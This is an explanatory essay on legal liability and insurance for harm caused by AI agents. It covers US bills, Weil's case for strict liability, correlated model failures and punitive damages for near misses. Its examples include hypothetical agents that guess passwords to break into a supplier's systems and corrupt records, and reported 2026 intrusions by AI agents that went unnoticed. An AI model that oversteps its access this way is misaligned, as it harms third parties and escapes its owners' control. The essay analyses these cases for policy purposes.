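The text of the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would treat AI systems as products and give victims four grounds for suing a developer:

- the developer did not take reasonable care over the design;
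- it did not take reasonable care over instructions or warnings;
- the system did not do what the developer had expressly promised;
- the system was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition when the developer sold or distributed it.

Only the last is strict liability, and the victim still has to prove the defect. For a claim about careless design, the victim must usually identify a reasonable alternative, as in American cases about cars. The supplier could propose an agent that cannot try passwords it has not been given, which would cost little. A court may also infer a defect from the circumstances if defects ordinarily cause that kind of incident. "Design" includes the system's unexpected skills and behaviours, so a developer could not easily answer that nobody had designed the agent to guess passwords.

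The bill's most important change for victims of agents is its definition of harm, which includes financial and reputational injury as well as bodily injury, property damage and some emotional distress. Under existing law, many American courts would reject the supplier's claim for lost sales.

However, the supplier might not be able to sue. The bill lets individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general sue. Its headings refer to "harm to business or consumer" and its definitions allow companies to be claimants, but it does not list companies among those who may sue. A court might treat the omission as a drafting mistake, or might apply the words as written. The bill would also do little for the victims of an escaped test, because the rules on defective design concern the product's condition at the time of sale or distribution.

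Under this bill, deployers, including ordinary users, would be liable like a developer only if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay in its place and could then try to recover the money. Otherwise, the workshop could leave the case once a solvent developer was a party to it. A user who carelessly switched off every approval step would not be liable under the bill, but the supplier could still sue for ordinary negligence under state law.

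The bill would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability. The integrator also counts as a developer, so it might lose the benefit of the $12,000 cap in its contract with the workshop. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the rules would apply to every lawsuit filed after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier. Applying the rules to earlier harm would help past victims, but the economic case for liability does not support it because it could not change how careful anyone was in the past.

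### Bills that followed the 2026 incidents

Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy responded to the hacking incidents with the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Roll Call, the plan would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

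Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. It is easier to prove than the intention to break into a particular computer that existing hacking law requires, but harder to prove than negligence. The supplier would have to show that the integrator knew its agents were likely to attack other systems and sold them anyway, or that the workshop knew this and let its agent run. A company that had overlooked the problem would owe nothing. Stanciuc describes a lower standard, under which developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. If that description is right, the supplier would have to prove something much closer to ordinary negligence.

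The bill is not law, and reports also differ on whether it has been introduced. On 1 October, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had introduced it, while Roll Call called it upcoming legislation.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, goes further in the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. She released a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Of the proposals in Congress, this one is closest to Germany's rule for cars, but it would make the developer liable instead of the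 keeper. The supplier would still have to prove that the agent caused the loss, but not that a better design existed or that an engineer was careless. Whether the integrator, the laboratory or both had to pay would depend on the definition of "developer".

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would help victims who cannot prove the intent that current hacking law requires. The rule is part of a larger scheme that would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and most of the scheme would take 18 months to start.

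Another draft bill, Republican senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's alert *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Under a duty of care, the victim normally has to prove that someone was careless, although the firm describes this duty as a move towards product liability.

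All these bills face an unfriendly Congress. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

### Immunity in return for openness

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed the RISE Act in June 2025. It would give AI developers immunity from civil claims over errors their products make while a doctor, lawyer, engineer or other licensed professional is using them for a client. In return, developers would have to publish documentation on how their systems work and where they fail, and keep it up to date. NBC News reported that the bill would not cover self-driving vehicles and would give no immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct. Congress has not passed the bill.

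*The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report from the American advocacy group ARI, calls liability the "stick" and immunity the "carrot" that companies earn through measures such as outside audits and disclosures. Immunity makes most sense when the professional using the AI can check its answer. An engineer can recalculate a load before approving a bridge, and the documentation helps the engineer decide which answers to check. When an agent acts overnight, nobody can check its work first, and the supplier never saw any documentation. The RISE Act would not affect the supplier's claim anyway, because a workshop buying hinges is not providing a professional service to a client.

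### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures and has no force until a state enacts it. It declares the development, training and release of frontier AI models to be an abnormally dangerous activity. A frontier developer would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as any of the following:

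- the death of at least 100 people;
- substantial injury or illness of at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- property damage of more than $1 billion within twelve months.

Deaths and injuries can reach the threshold in a single event, or over twelve months across all of one developer's models. If a company's models caused 99 deaths in separate accidents in a year, the families would have to rely on existing law. After one more death that year, all 100 families could claim without proving fault or a defect. A family that sued early would not know which rule applied, and the developer would have a strong reason to dispute the hundredth case.

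This bill is meant to deal with losses too large for any victim or deployer to absorb. The supplier would get nothing under it, and Hugging Face most likely wouldn't either.

The frontier developers in a model's "chain of development" would be jointly and severally liable. A developer that paid the victims could recover from the others in proportion to how much each had contributed to the harm. For example, if laboratory A trained a model, laboratory B made it much more capable and a disaster caused $2 billion of damage, the victims could collect the full sum from A. If a court found that B had contributed three quarters of the cause, A could then recover $1.5 billion from B, provided B could pay.

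Deployers, integrators, resellers, cloud providers, universities and users would be exempt unless they were affiliated with the developer, but they would remain liable under other laws. Developers could not use contracts to make their customers cover the cost. The institute argues that developers now routinely pass liability to companies with little ability to test or safeguard the models.

For open-weight models, the developer would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years of release, including harm from models that others derive from the weights. This rule is milder than the general one, which has no time limit and does not require harm to be foreseeable. But the general rule also covers developers that release weights, and the text is unclear about whether the milder rule replaces it. A court might have to decide whether liability ends after five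 years.

The definition of a frontier developer also has a gap, because it covers only companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that built an equally dangerous model with less computation would not be covered. Nor would a small firm that downloaded a model and removed its safeguards, at least under this bill.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a companion model bill, covers smaller losses and more types of defendant. It would classify frontier models as products, and victims would have to prove a defect. Deployers and distributors would be jointly liable with the developer to the extent that their conduct contributed to the harm. A court would consider whether a person could have stopped the system in time, so it might give little weight to an approval button that an employee has to press 300 times a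 day. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. But each state's existing law would still determine which types of loss victims can recover, so the supplier might still be unable to claim its lost sales.

| Proposal and status | Who pays, and on what standard | Harm covered | Defences and limits | Deployers and users |
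|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament draft (2020), never enacted | The operator: strictly for high-risk AI, otherwise unless it proves care | Injury, property damage, serious immaterial harm with economic loss | Force majeure; caps of €2 million and €1 million | Liable if they are operators |
| AI Liability Directive (2022), withdrawn | Whoever was at fault | Whatever national law covers | The defendant can rebut the presumptions | Liable if at fault |
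| AI LEAD Act (2025), in committee | The developer, for carelessness, a broken promise or a defect | Bodily, property, financial, reputational and emotional harm | No strict liability for harm caused solely by an unforeseen modification | Liable for modification or intentional misuse, or if the developer cannot answer for the harm |
| RISE Act (2025), not passed | The developer is immune if it publishes documentation | Errors in professional services | No immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct | The professional stays responsible |
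| AI Agent Accountability Act (2026), not passed | The developer, for reckless design | Hacking | Carelessness alone may not be enough | Liable for reckless deployment |
| CLAIM Act (2026), discussion draft | The developer, strictly | Harm caused by its agents | Reasonable care is no defence | The draft concentrates on developers |
| SAFE AI Act (2026), discussion draft | The developer, for unintended actions | Harm to third parties | Lack of intent is no defence | The draft concentrates on developers |
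| ARCH Act, model bill | Frontier developers, strictly and jointly | Catastrophic harm only | Autonomy is no defence; five-year rule for open weights | Exempt |

### Weil's argument for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil made the most developed case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It builds on the economic argument about risks that remain after reasonable care:

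1. A company that trains and releases a powerful AI system receives most of the profit, while outsiders bear much of the risk.
2. Under negligence, a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take. Nobody yet knows how to make an advanced system reliably safe, so a company can take every recognised precaution and still release a dangerous one.
3. Courts rarely ask whether the company should have built or released the system at all.
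4. Product liability does not solve the problem, because a claim about design usually requires a safer alternative that was available at the time.
5. Companies should therefore pay for the harm even if the victim cannot prove fault or a defect.

Suppose a developer can release an agent now and earn $100 million. With the usual precautions, the agent has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of damage, an expected harm of $50 million. Six more months of safety research would cost $20 million, including lost sales, and reduce the chance to 0.2%.

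| Developer's choice | Profit before liability | Expected harm | Profit under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Release after more research | $80 million | $10 million | $70 million |

Under negligence, the developer releases the agent now if a court would not consider it careless to skip the research. Under strict liability, the developer waits for the research, which is also better for society. No judge or regulator has to know in advance that the research is worthwhile. Weil regards this as a major advantage over detailed safety rules, because the company usually knows more about its system than any official.

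Weil thinks that courts could reach this result by treating the training and deployment of the most unpredictable systems as abnormally dangerous, and that legislators could do it more directly. The argument covers only systems whose abilities are hard to predict or control, not every program that uses machine learning, so it is closer to the ARCH Act than to the AI LEAD Act.

The reasoning is sound if the developer makes the most important decisions, but it is less complete where users make them. If the integrator always pays for harm caused by the workshop's agent, the workshop has little reason to keep its approval steps on. The integrator could charge careless customers more, as car insurers do, but only if it can see how they use the product. Germany's keeper rule has the opposite weakness, since it puts pressure on the user and reaches the maker only through recourse. The argument also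 assumes that the company could pay the $5 billion. Weil's answer for losses the company couldn't pay involves punitive damages.

### Would it slow innovation?

Critics object that strict liability would make companies abandon useful products, and this objection has had political influence. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with liability provisions for large AI developers. Partly because of the controversy over that bill, several states turned to bills that focus less on liability and require companies to publish safety plans (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

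Weil replies that the cost depends on the danger. If the agent's chance of causing the disaster is 0.01%, the developer's expected liability is $500,000, and it will release the product immediately. Companies that believe their systems are safe should not expect to pay much. But insurers may be less confident than the companies and charge more because of their uncertainty. Higher premiums would be harder on a start-up than on a large laboratory that can cover its own losses.

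The bills differ in how widely they apply. The ARCH Act would affect only a few very large developers. The US Senate bill covers any software that uses "algorithmic or computational methods" to affect or facilitate decisions, which could include a spreadsheet. Small software companies have good reason to object to that definition, although they would be strictly liable only for defects.

### Open models

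The innovation argument is stronger for developers of open-weight models, because they give their weights away and cannot raise prices to cover liability as a company selling access to an agent can. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $10 million in related business, give $30 million of benefits to researchers who pay nothing, and cause $20 million of expected harm. The release would leave society $20 million better off, but a strictly liable developer would lose $10 million by releasing the model, so it would keep the model to itself.

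One reply is that the public should pay for public benefits. The government could subsidise the model, whereas without liability the victims would in effect subsidise the researchers' gains. This is right in principle, but legislators who enact the liability rule may never provide the subsidy. Another reply is that the decision to release weights deserves particular care because a developer cannot recall them once published. The ARCH Act's five-year limit is an attempt at a compromise. It would let developers stop setting money aside after five years, though a model could still do harm after that.

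### Misuse by users

The White House's National Policy Framework for AI of March 2026 opposes holding developers responsible for any misuse of their tools by third parties, according to The Fulcrum. On this view, if a criminal used an agent to attack a power station, the criminal would have to pay for the damage, not the agent's developer.

The main difficulty is that criminals are often untraceable or too poor to pay damages. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warned US senators that existing law would do too little to deter malicious use of AI. A developer can often prevent misuse at little expense by refusing certain requests or blocking suspicious accounts, but it has less reason to do so if it never pays for the resulting harm. It also matters whether anyone misused the agent. In the workshop's case nobody did, since the workshop asked for hinges and nobody told the agent to break in.

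The AI LEAD Act and the ARCH Act treat misuse differently. Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer can be strictly liable if its product was defective when someone misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and a deployer who intentionally misuses the product is also liable. The ARCH Act has no exception for misuse, so a developer could have to pay for a terrorist attack that it had done everything possible to prevent, and could not recover anything from a careless deployer under the Act. A right of recourse against the person who misused the model would be fairer, even if it were seldom worth much.

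### Competition with China

At a Senate hearing in September 2026, the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst emphasised the need to stay ahead of China, according to Roll Call. Strict liability would raise American developers' costs. China's Supreme People's Court generally applies fault liability to AI, so a Chinese developer may face a lighter rule at home.

Lawmakers can reduce this disadvantage by applying the rule based on where the harm occurs. The ARCH Act would cover any frontier developer whose model harmed a resident of the state. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint a representative in the United States to receive lawsuits. Those that failed to do so could not deploy their systems there, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

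Collecting the money would be harder. If the workshop had used a free Chinese model and the supplier could not reach the model's developer, the AI LEAD Act would allow a court to make the workshop pay instead. That would give American firms a reason to prefer developers they can sue, but could leave small businesses owing very large sums. Neither bill would affect competition in other countries, where Chinese companies could sell agents without these costs. How serious this is depends on the size of the liability compared with what developers already spend on computing and staff, and nobody has good figures for it.

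### The Trump administration's position

Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has also said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

The administration's support for liability is hard to reconcile with its March framework, which, according to The Fulcrum, also urged Congress to avoid open-ended liability that could produce excessive lawsuits. The two positions are consistent only if making developers "liable for what they build" means enforcing existing law. The supplier would then have to prove negligence, and might still recover nothing for its lost sales. The Justice Department could not make up for this by prosecuting the integrator, because the main hacking law requires intent.

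Relying on existing law also means waiting for judges to interpret it. Reason (2025) suggested that two lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, could soon clarify whether AI companies owe a duty of care. The parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. As in the early robotaxi cases, the settlement set no precedent for later claimants.

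## What if the liable party cannot pay?

Liability compensates victims only if the liable party can pay. A *judgment-proof* defendant, who cannot pay in full, also has too little reason to prevent accidents, because they can lose only what they own, even if the harm is greater.

Suppose a software firm with assets of $10 million sells an AI agent that controls equipment in power stations. Each year the agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a blackout costing $1 billion, so the expected harm is $1 million a year. But the firm can pay at most $10 million, so even under strict liability its expected liability is only $10,000 a year. Assume the agent earns the firm $300,000 a year and benefits society in no other way.

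| Firm's decision | Yearly result for society | Yearly result for the firm under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the agent | 300,000 − 1,000,000 = −$700,000 | 300,000 − 10,000 = $290,000 |
| Spend $200,000 on tests that halve the risk | 500,000 − 200,000 = a gain of $300,000 | 5,000 − 200,000 = a loss of $195,000 |

The firm therefore sells the agent and skips the tests. Strict liability can even be less effective than negligence here. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that negligence gives poor defendants a stronger incentive to take care, because doing so frees them from liability altogether. If a precaution cost $8,000 a year and halved the risk, the firm would refuse it under strict liability because it would save only $5,000. Under negligence, it would take the precaution because it would save the whole $10,000. Neither rule would lead it to pay for the tests.

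The firm is also unlikely to buy insurance voluntarily. A fair premium for full cover would be $1 million a year, and 99% of that would cover damage the firm could not have paid for without insurance.

A company can deliberately make itself judgment-proof. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), the owner of a New York taxi fleet had allegedly divided it among ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance of $10,000. The state's highest court held that this alone did not make the owner personally liable to an injured pedestrian. A large AI company might likewise put its riskiest agent in a subsidiary with few assets.

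### How motor law finds the money

Motor law usually requires vehicle keepers to buy insurance. If the software firm likewise had to insure against the full $1 billion, it would pay a premium of about $1 million a year and stop selling an agent worth only $300,000. If the agent were worth $2 million, the firm would keep selling it, and would buy the tests if the insurer then cut the premium by $500,000.

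This depends on the insurer knowing whether the firm ran the tests. If the insurer cannot tell, testing does not lower the firm's premium. The firm may then take less care than an uninsured one, because its own $10 million is no longer at risk. Shavell points out that an insurer can easily check whether a power company has installed a safety device, but not how well it trains its staff. Similarly, an insurer could more easily check whether an agent has an approval step than whether anyone reads the plans before approving them.

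In countries such as Germany and Britain, victims can often claim directly from the motor insurer, so they are paid even if the keeper is bankrupt. Compensation funds cover victims of uninsured or unknown drivers. Shavell notes that motor insurers in New Jersey contributed to a fund for victims who could not collect their damages. A similar fund for AI agents could pay a furniture supplier that never found out whose agent had corrupted its records. But it would also attract false claims, since a business could blame an unknown agent for its own mistakes. Insured firms would bear the cost of harm caused by uninsured ones, so the fund would need a way to make uninsured firms repay it.

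### What insurers charge for driverless taxis and robots

Browning (2026) reports in *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* that Allianz Partners and Waymo are developing motor fleet, general liability and product liability cover for self-driving vehicles, starting in Germany. If the same insurer covers both the keeper and the manufacturer, it has little reason to spend years on a recourse claim between them.

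PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) gives some prices:

- Lemonade charges Tesla drivers about 50% less per mile while Full Self-Driving is on.
- Tokio Marine planned to sell cover for AI robots from November 2026 at about 20% more than conventional industrial insurance. The policy also pays the wages of workers who replace a broken robot.
- The Chinese insurer CPIC sells cover for humanoid robots by the day, week or month.

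Lemonade's discount shows that an insurer can charge less for the miles software drove if it knows which miles those were. The discount doesn't show what it would cost to insure a driverless car, because a Tesla driver using the software must still supervise it.

Other insurers are more cautious. NAMIC, an American insurers' association, wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of crashes, and on repair costs, before insurers set different premiums for automated miles (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). In Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026), an underwriter warns that fewer injuries may not reduce robotaxi liability losses in American courts. ("Nuclear verdicts" are exceptionally large jury awards.) For example, if the 26 injury claims expected from human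 drivers in the Waymo study cost $100,000 each, they would total $2.6 million, less than a single $3 million verdict against a robotaxi company.

These disagreements are about price, and insurers are still willing to sell the cover. In *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) expect demand for motor insurance to fall as liability moves from drivers to manufacturers, because manufacturers can more easily bear their own losses. They expect AI agents to create new demand, although agents are harder to insure.

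### Loss history, independent losses and a ceiling

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six tests of whether a risk is insurable. Losses should be accidental, largely independent of each other, and subject to an upper limit. Insurers should be able to estimate how often losses will happen and how much they will cost. The premium should be acceptable to both sides, and customers should not be able to cause losses deliberately or stop taking care because they are insured.

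Insurers have little loss history for AI agents. After the 2026 hacking incidents, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The small number of claims does not prove that agents are safe, because American courts reject many claims for purely financial loss. If a strict liability rule covered such losses, past claims would be a poor guide to future ones.

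The history also goes out of date quickly. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that agents change too fast for insurers to take their usual approach of offering a little cover and expanding it as claims data accumulate. They suggest that insurers test agents directly and use the results to set premiums, much as cyber insurers use simulated attacks. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and so has an interest in showing this can work, but the suggestion does address Shavell's concern about insurers that cannot observe care.

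The bigger difficulty is that AI agents' failures may not be independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that use AI agents, and each has a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim in any year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If each agent fails for its own reasons, the number of claims will usually be between 80 and 120. If all the agents run on the same model and fail only when a shared flaw makes them all fail at once, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 1% chance of owing $1 billion.

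| | Separate failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost in most years | $8 million to $12 million | Nothing |
| Cost in the worst year of a hundred | About $12 million | $1 billion |

In the first case, the insurer can collect $13 million in premiums and almost always make a profit. In the second, it needs access to about $1 billion. Adding customers makes losses more predictable in the first case, but it increases the potential loss in the second because the same flaw would affect the new customers too.

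Real portfolios lie somewhere between these extremes, since businesses give their agents different tools and instructions. But Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the only genuinely new insurance problem among the 55 AI threats they examined. Self-driving cars also share software, but a fleet company can suspend service when it discovers a fault, as Waymo did with freeway trips. An AI laboratory can also withdraw a hosted model, but not an open-weight one, and thousands of agents may have acted before anyone notices the fault.

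*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) illustrates the possible cost by assuming a 1% chance of a shared failure that costs each customer $50,000 on average. This adds $50 million to the expected cost for a provider with 100,000 customers, and $5 billion for one with ten million. Those figures average over good and bad years. If the failure happened, it would cost $5 billion for the smaller provider and $500 billion for the larger one. The global cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

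Insurers can protect themselves by capping what each policy pays, but victims' losses can exceed the cap. Even modest payouts also add up when thousands of customers claim at once.

### AI exclusions in ordinary policies

Most businesses never bought insurance for AI agents, but their existing policies may cover harm the agents cause because nothing in those policies excludes it. Insurers call this "silent AI". For example, if the property company's agent turned off the heating and flooded the bookshop, the company's general liability policy might pay the $40,000 because it covers water damage.

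The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI in July 2025. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from products and completed work.

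According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), the definition covers any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and computer code. Most AI agents would probably meet it. If the property company's policy included the broadest exclusion, its insurer could refuse to pay for the flood. The company would still be liable if it had been careless, so the bookshop's compensation would depend on whether the company could pay with its own money.

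*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a count of these exclusions by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace. By 31 July 2026, Trades Coverage had found 4,078 records of insurers filing them with state regulators, a rapid rise from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 were already in force. Each record means that an insurer may use the exclusion for one type of policy in one state, so the count does not measure how many customers have lost cover. Trades Coverage sells insurance, so it benefits when contractors worry about gaps in their cover.

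The words "arising out of" could exclude much more than accidents caused by agents. A contractor might use AI only for one estimate on a building job. Rosanes notes that the exclusion could apply to a claim if that estimate contributed to a later injury. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, told investors that AI will become impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. Marsh would profit from arranging more insurance, but Studer is probably right that such broad wording will lead to disputes.

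These exclusions matter less for the supplier whose records an agent corrupted, because general liability policies usually don't cover lost data anyway. The supplier's own cyber policy might pay for restoring the records and for lost sales, since the agent guessed a password to get in. Its insurer could then try to recover the money from the workshop. Claims Journal reports that most cyber insurers are clarifying their policies instead of excluding AI. Cover is harder to establish when an agent causes damage using access its owner gave it, because many policies pay only after a security breach. Some insurers are also discussing exclusions for losses that a single model causes at many organisations.

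### Specialist cover

A small market has developed for the risks that ordinary policies leave out. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell cover for problems such as models that perform badly, give false answers or infringe intellectual property. In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell introduced a separate liability policy for small and medium-sized firms that use AI agents (Rosanes 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

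Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products, existing types of policy, and exclusions, but relied on insurers' public statements. They warn that an insurer's marketing may describe more cover than the contract provides, so buyers still need to check the terms. Contractors may also have trouble finding a suitable product. Trades Coverage found no separate policy approved by state regulators that would restore the cover contractors lose through the AI exclusions.

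Trout and colleagues believe that large companies could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. But they advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the models, at least while those losses remain uninsurable. This exclusion is sensible for an insurer trying to stay solvent, but it could leave victims without specialist cover in the kind of accident that bankrupts many defendants at once.

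### Making insurance compulsory

Weil and colleagues recommend compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. For ordinary losses, such as the flooded bookshop, this could work much as it does for cars. It would be harder for the software firm with a possible loss of $1 billion. If legislators required only $10 million of cover, 99% of that loss would be uninsured, but requiring the full $1 billion would effectively ban the agent if no insurer would sell that much cover.

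A ban on uninsured agents might be justified, but insurers would then decide which agents to allow, and they may refuse cover because they lack data rather than because an agent is dangerous. Legislators would also have to stop insurers from excluding flaws shared by many agents, or a policy would meet the insurance requirement without protecting most victims. Insurers might respond by leaving the market. Trout and colleagues recall that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the loss of terrorism cover delayed construction projects and grounded aircraft.

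Legislators could instead require companies to have enough assets to pay for the harm themselves. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, objects that this may exclude companies whose activities are worth the risk. If the software firm's agent were worth $5 million a year, the firm could pay for the expected harm of $1 million, but it would fail a requirement to have $1 billion in assets.

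Another option is to make a wealthier company liable as well. If the laboratory that supplied the model had to pay when the software firm could not, it would have a reason to check how the firm used the model, and could refuse to supply the firm. This helps only if the laboratory can influence the firm's behaviour. Otherwise the firm would have even less reason to be careful, since the laboratory's money would be at risk.

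### A capped fund on the nuclear model

The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 is the best-known American attempt to deal with losses too large for one company. Congress passed it when private insurers would not sell enough cover for nuclear power stations. Compensation comes in layers:

1. The operator buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site.
2. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute, up to roughly $165 million per reactor.
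3. The two layers provide about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing above that, although Congress has committed itself to considering further compensation.

After a serious enough accident, operators also give up the defence that they were not at fault. The second layer has never been used. The first layer easily covered the roughly $71 million that insurers paid after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

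Suppose five AI developers joined a similar scheme. Each buys $1 billion of insurance and promises to pay up to $10 billion if any of them causes a disaster. One developer then causes $100 billion of damage.

| Who bears the loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| The responsible developer's insurer | $1 billion |
| The responsible developer | $10 billion |
| The other four developers | $40 billion |
| Victims or taxpayers | $49 billion |

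Victims would receive $51 billion, much more than most companies could pay alone, without having to find out who was careless. But the responsible developer and its insurer would bear only 11% of the damage. If the disaster had a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, the expected harm would be $100 million, but the developer would take only about $11 million of it into account. A $20 million precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $50 million but save the developer only $5.5 million. The cap would therefore subsidize risk-taking by any developer rich enough to pay the full $100 billion.

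The other developers would have a reason to watch their careless competitor, since they might have to pay for its mistakes. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. AI developers might be less willing to show rivals their models. A scheme with only five members could also easily fail if one goes bankrupt or refuses to join, and a disaster that destroyed confidence in AI could make all five poorer just when they had to pay.

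A government could cover losses above the cap and charge developers for the guarantee. Trout and colleagues suggest public backstops, along with a mutual insurer owned by the developers and bonds whose investors lose money after a disaster. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* recommends private insurance for ordinary harm and a public or pooled layer for shared failures. Developers' incentives would then depend on how the charge is set, because if careful and reckless developers pay the same, neither saves money by reducing risk.

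The same objection applies to the no-fault funds that ARI discusses for AI agents. If such a fund replaces liability altogether, its contributions must vary with risk, so its administrators must estimate the risks that insurers found too hard to price.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Some disasters would be too large for any fund to cover, and might leave nobody able to sue. Weil's 2024 article on tort law and catastrophic risk proposes making developers pay earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the larger danger. The victim would receive ordinary compensation, and the court would add punitive damages based on the uninsurable harm the developer had risked.

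Suppose an AI system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $100 million. It also has a 1% chance of first causing a $2 million accident that reveals the same danger. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages after that accident, the developer's expected punitive payment is 1% of that, or $100 million. The developer then has a reason to reduce the risk in advance, even though it could never pay for the disaster itself.

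The calculation requires a court to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If the true chance of disaster were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $1 billion instead of $10 billion, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten. The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be acceptable, and here they would be 5,000 times the compensation. Courts also normally require malice or recklessness, whereas Weil's argument applies to careful developers too.

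The judgment-proof problem also arises here. A developer with $1 billion would treat the $10 billion award as a $1 billion award, so its expected payment would be only $10 million. Weil and colleagues combine larger punitive damages with compulsory insurance and expect insurers to cover liability for near misses. But some states, including California and New York, generally forbid insurance against punitive damages because it would weaken the punishment. Those states would have to change that rule to allow the proposed insurance.

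Weil's proposal also gives developers a reason to prevent near misses without making a disaster less likely. Suppose a developer trained its agents to avoid small break-ins that lead to lawsuits, and this cut the chance of a near miss from 1% to 0.1% but left the chance of a disaster unchanged. Its expected payment would fall from $100 million to $10 million. Weil would tie the award to how closely the accident was connected with the larger risk, but a court would have to understand the system very well to notice this kind of change.

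Developers would also have a strong reason to keep near misses secret. The organisations that Anthropic contacted in 2026 had not noticed Claude's intrusions. If reporting such an intrusion could cost a developer billions, it might decide not to look for one. Legislators could reduce the award against developers that report promptly and increase it against those that conceal an accident, but the reduction would have to be large for reporting to cost less than staying silent.
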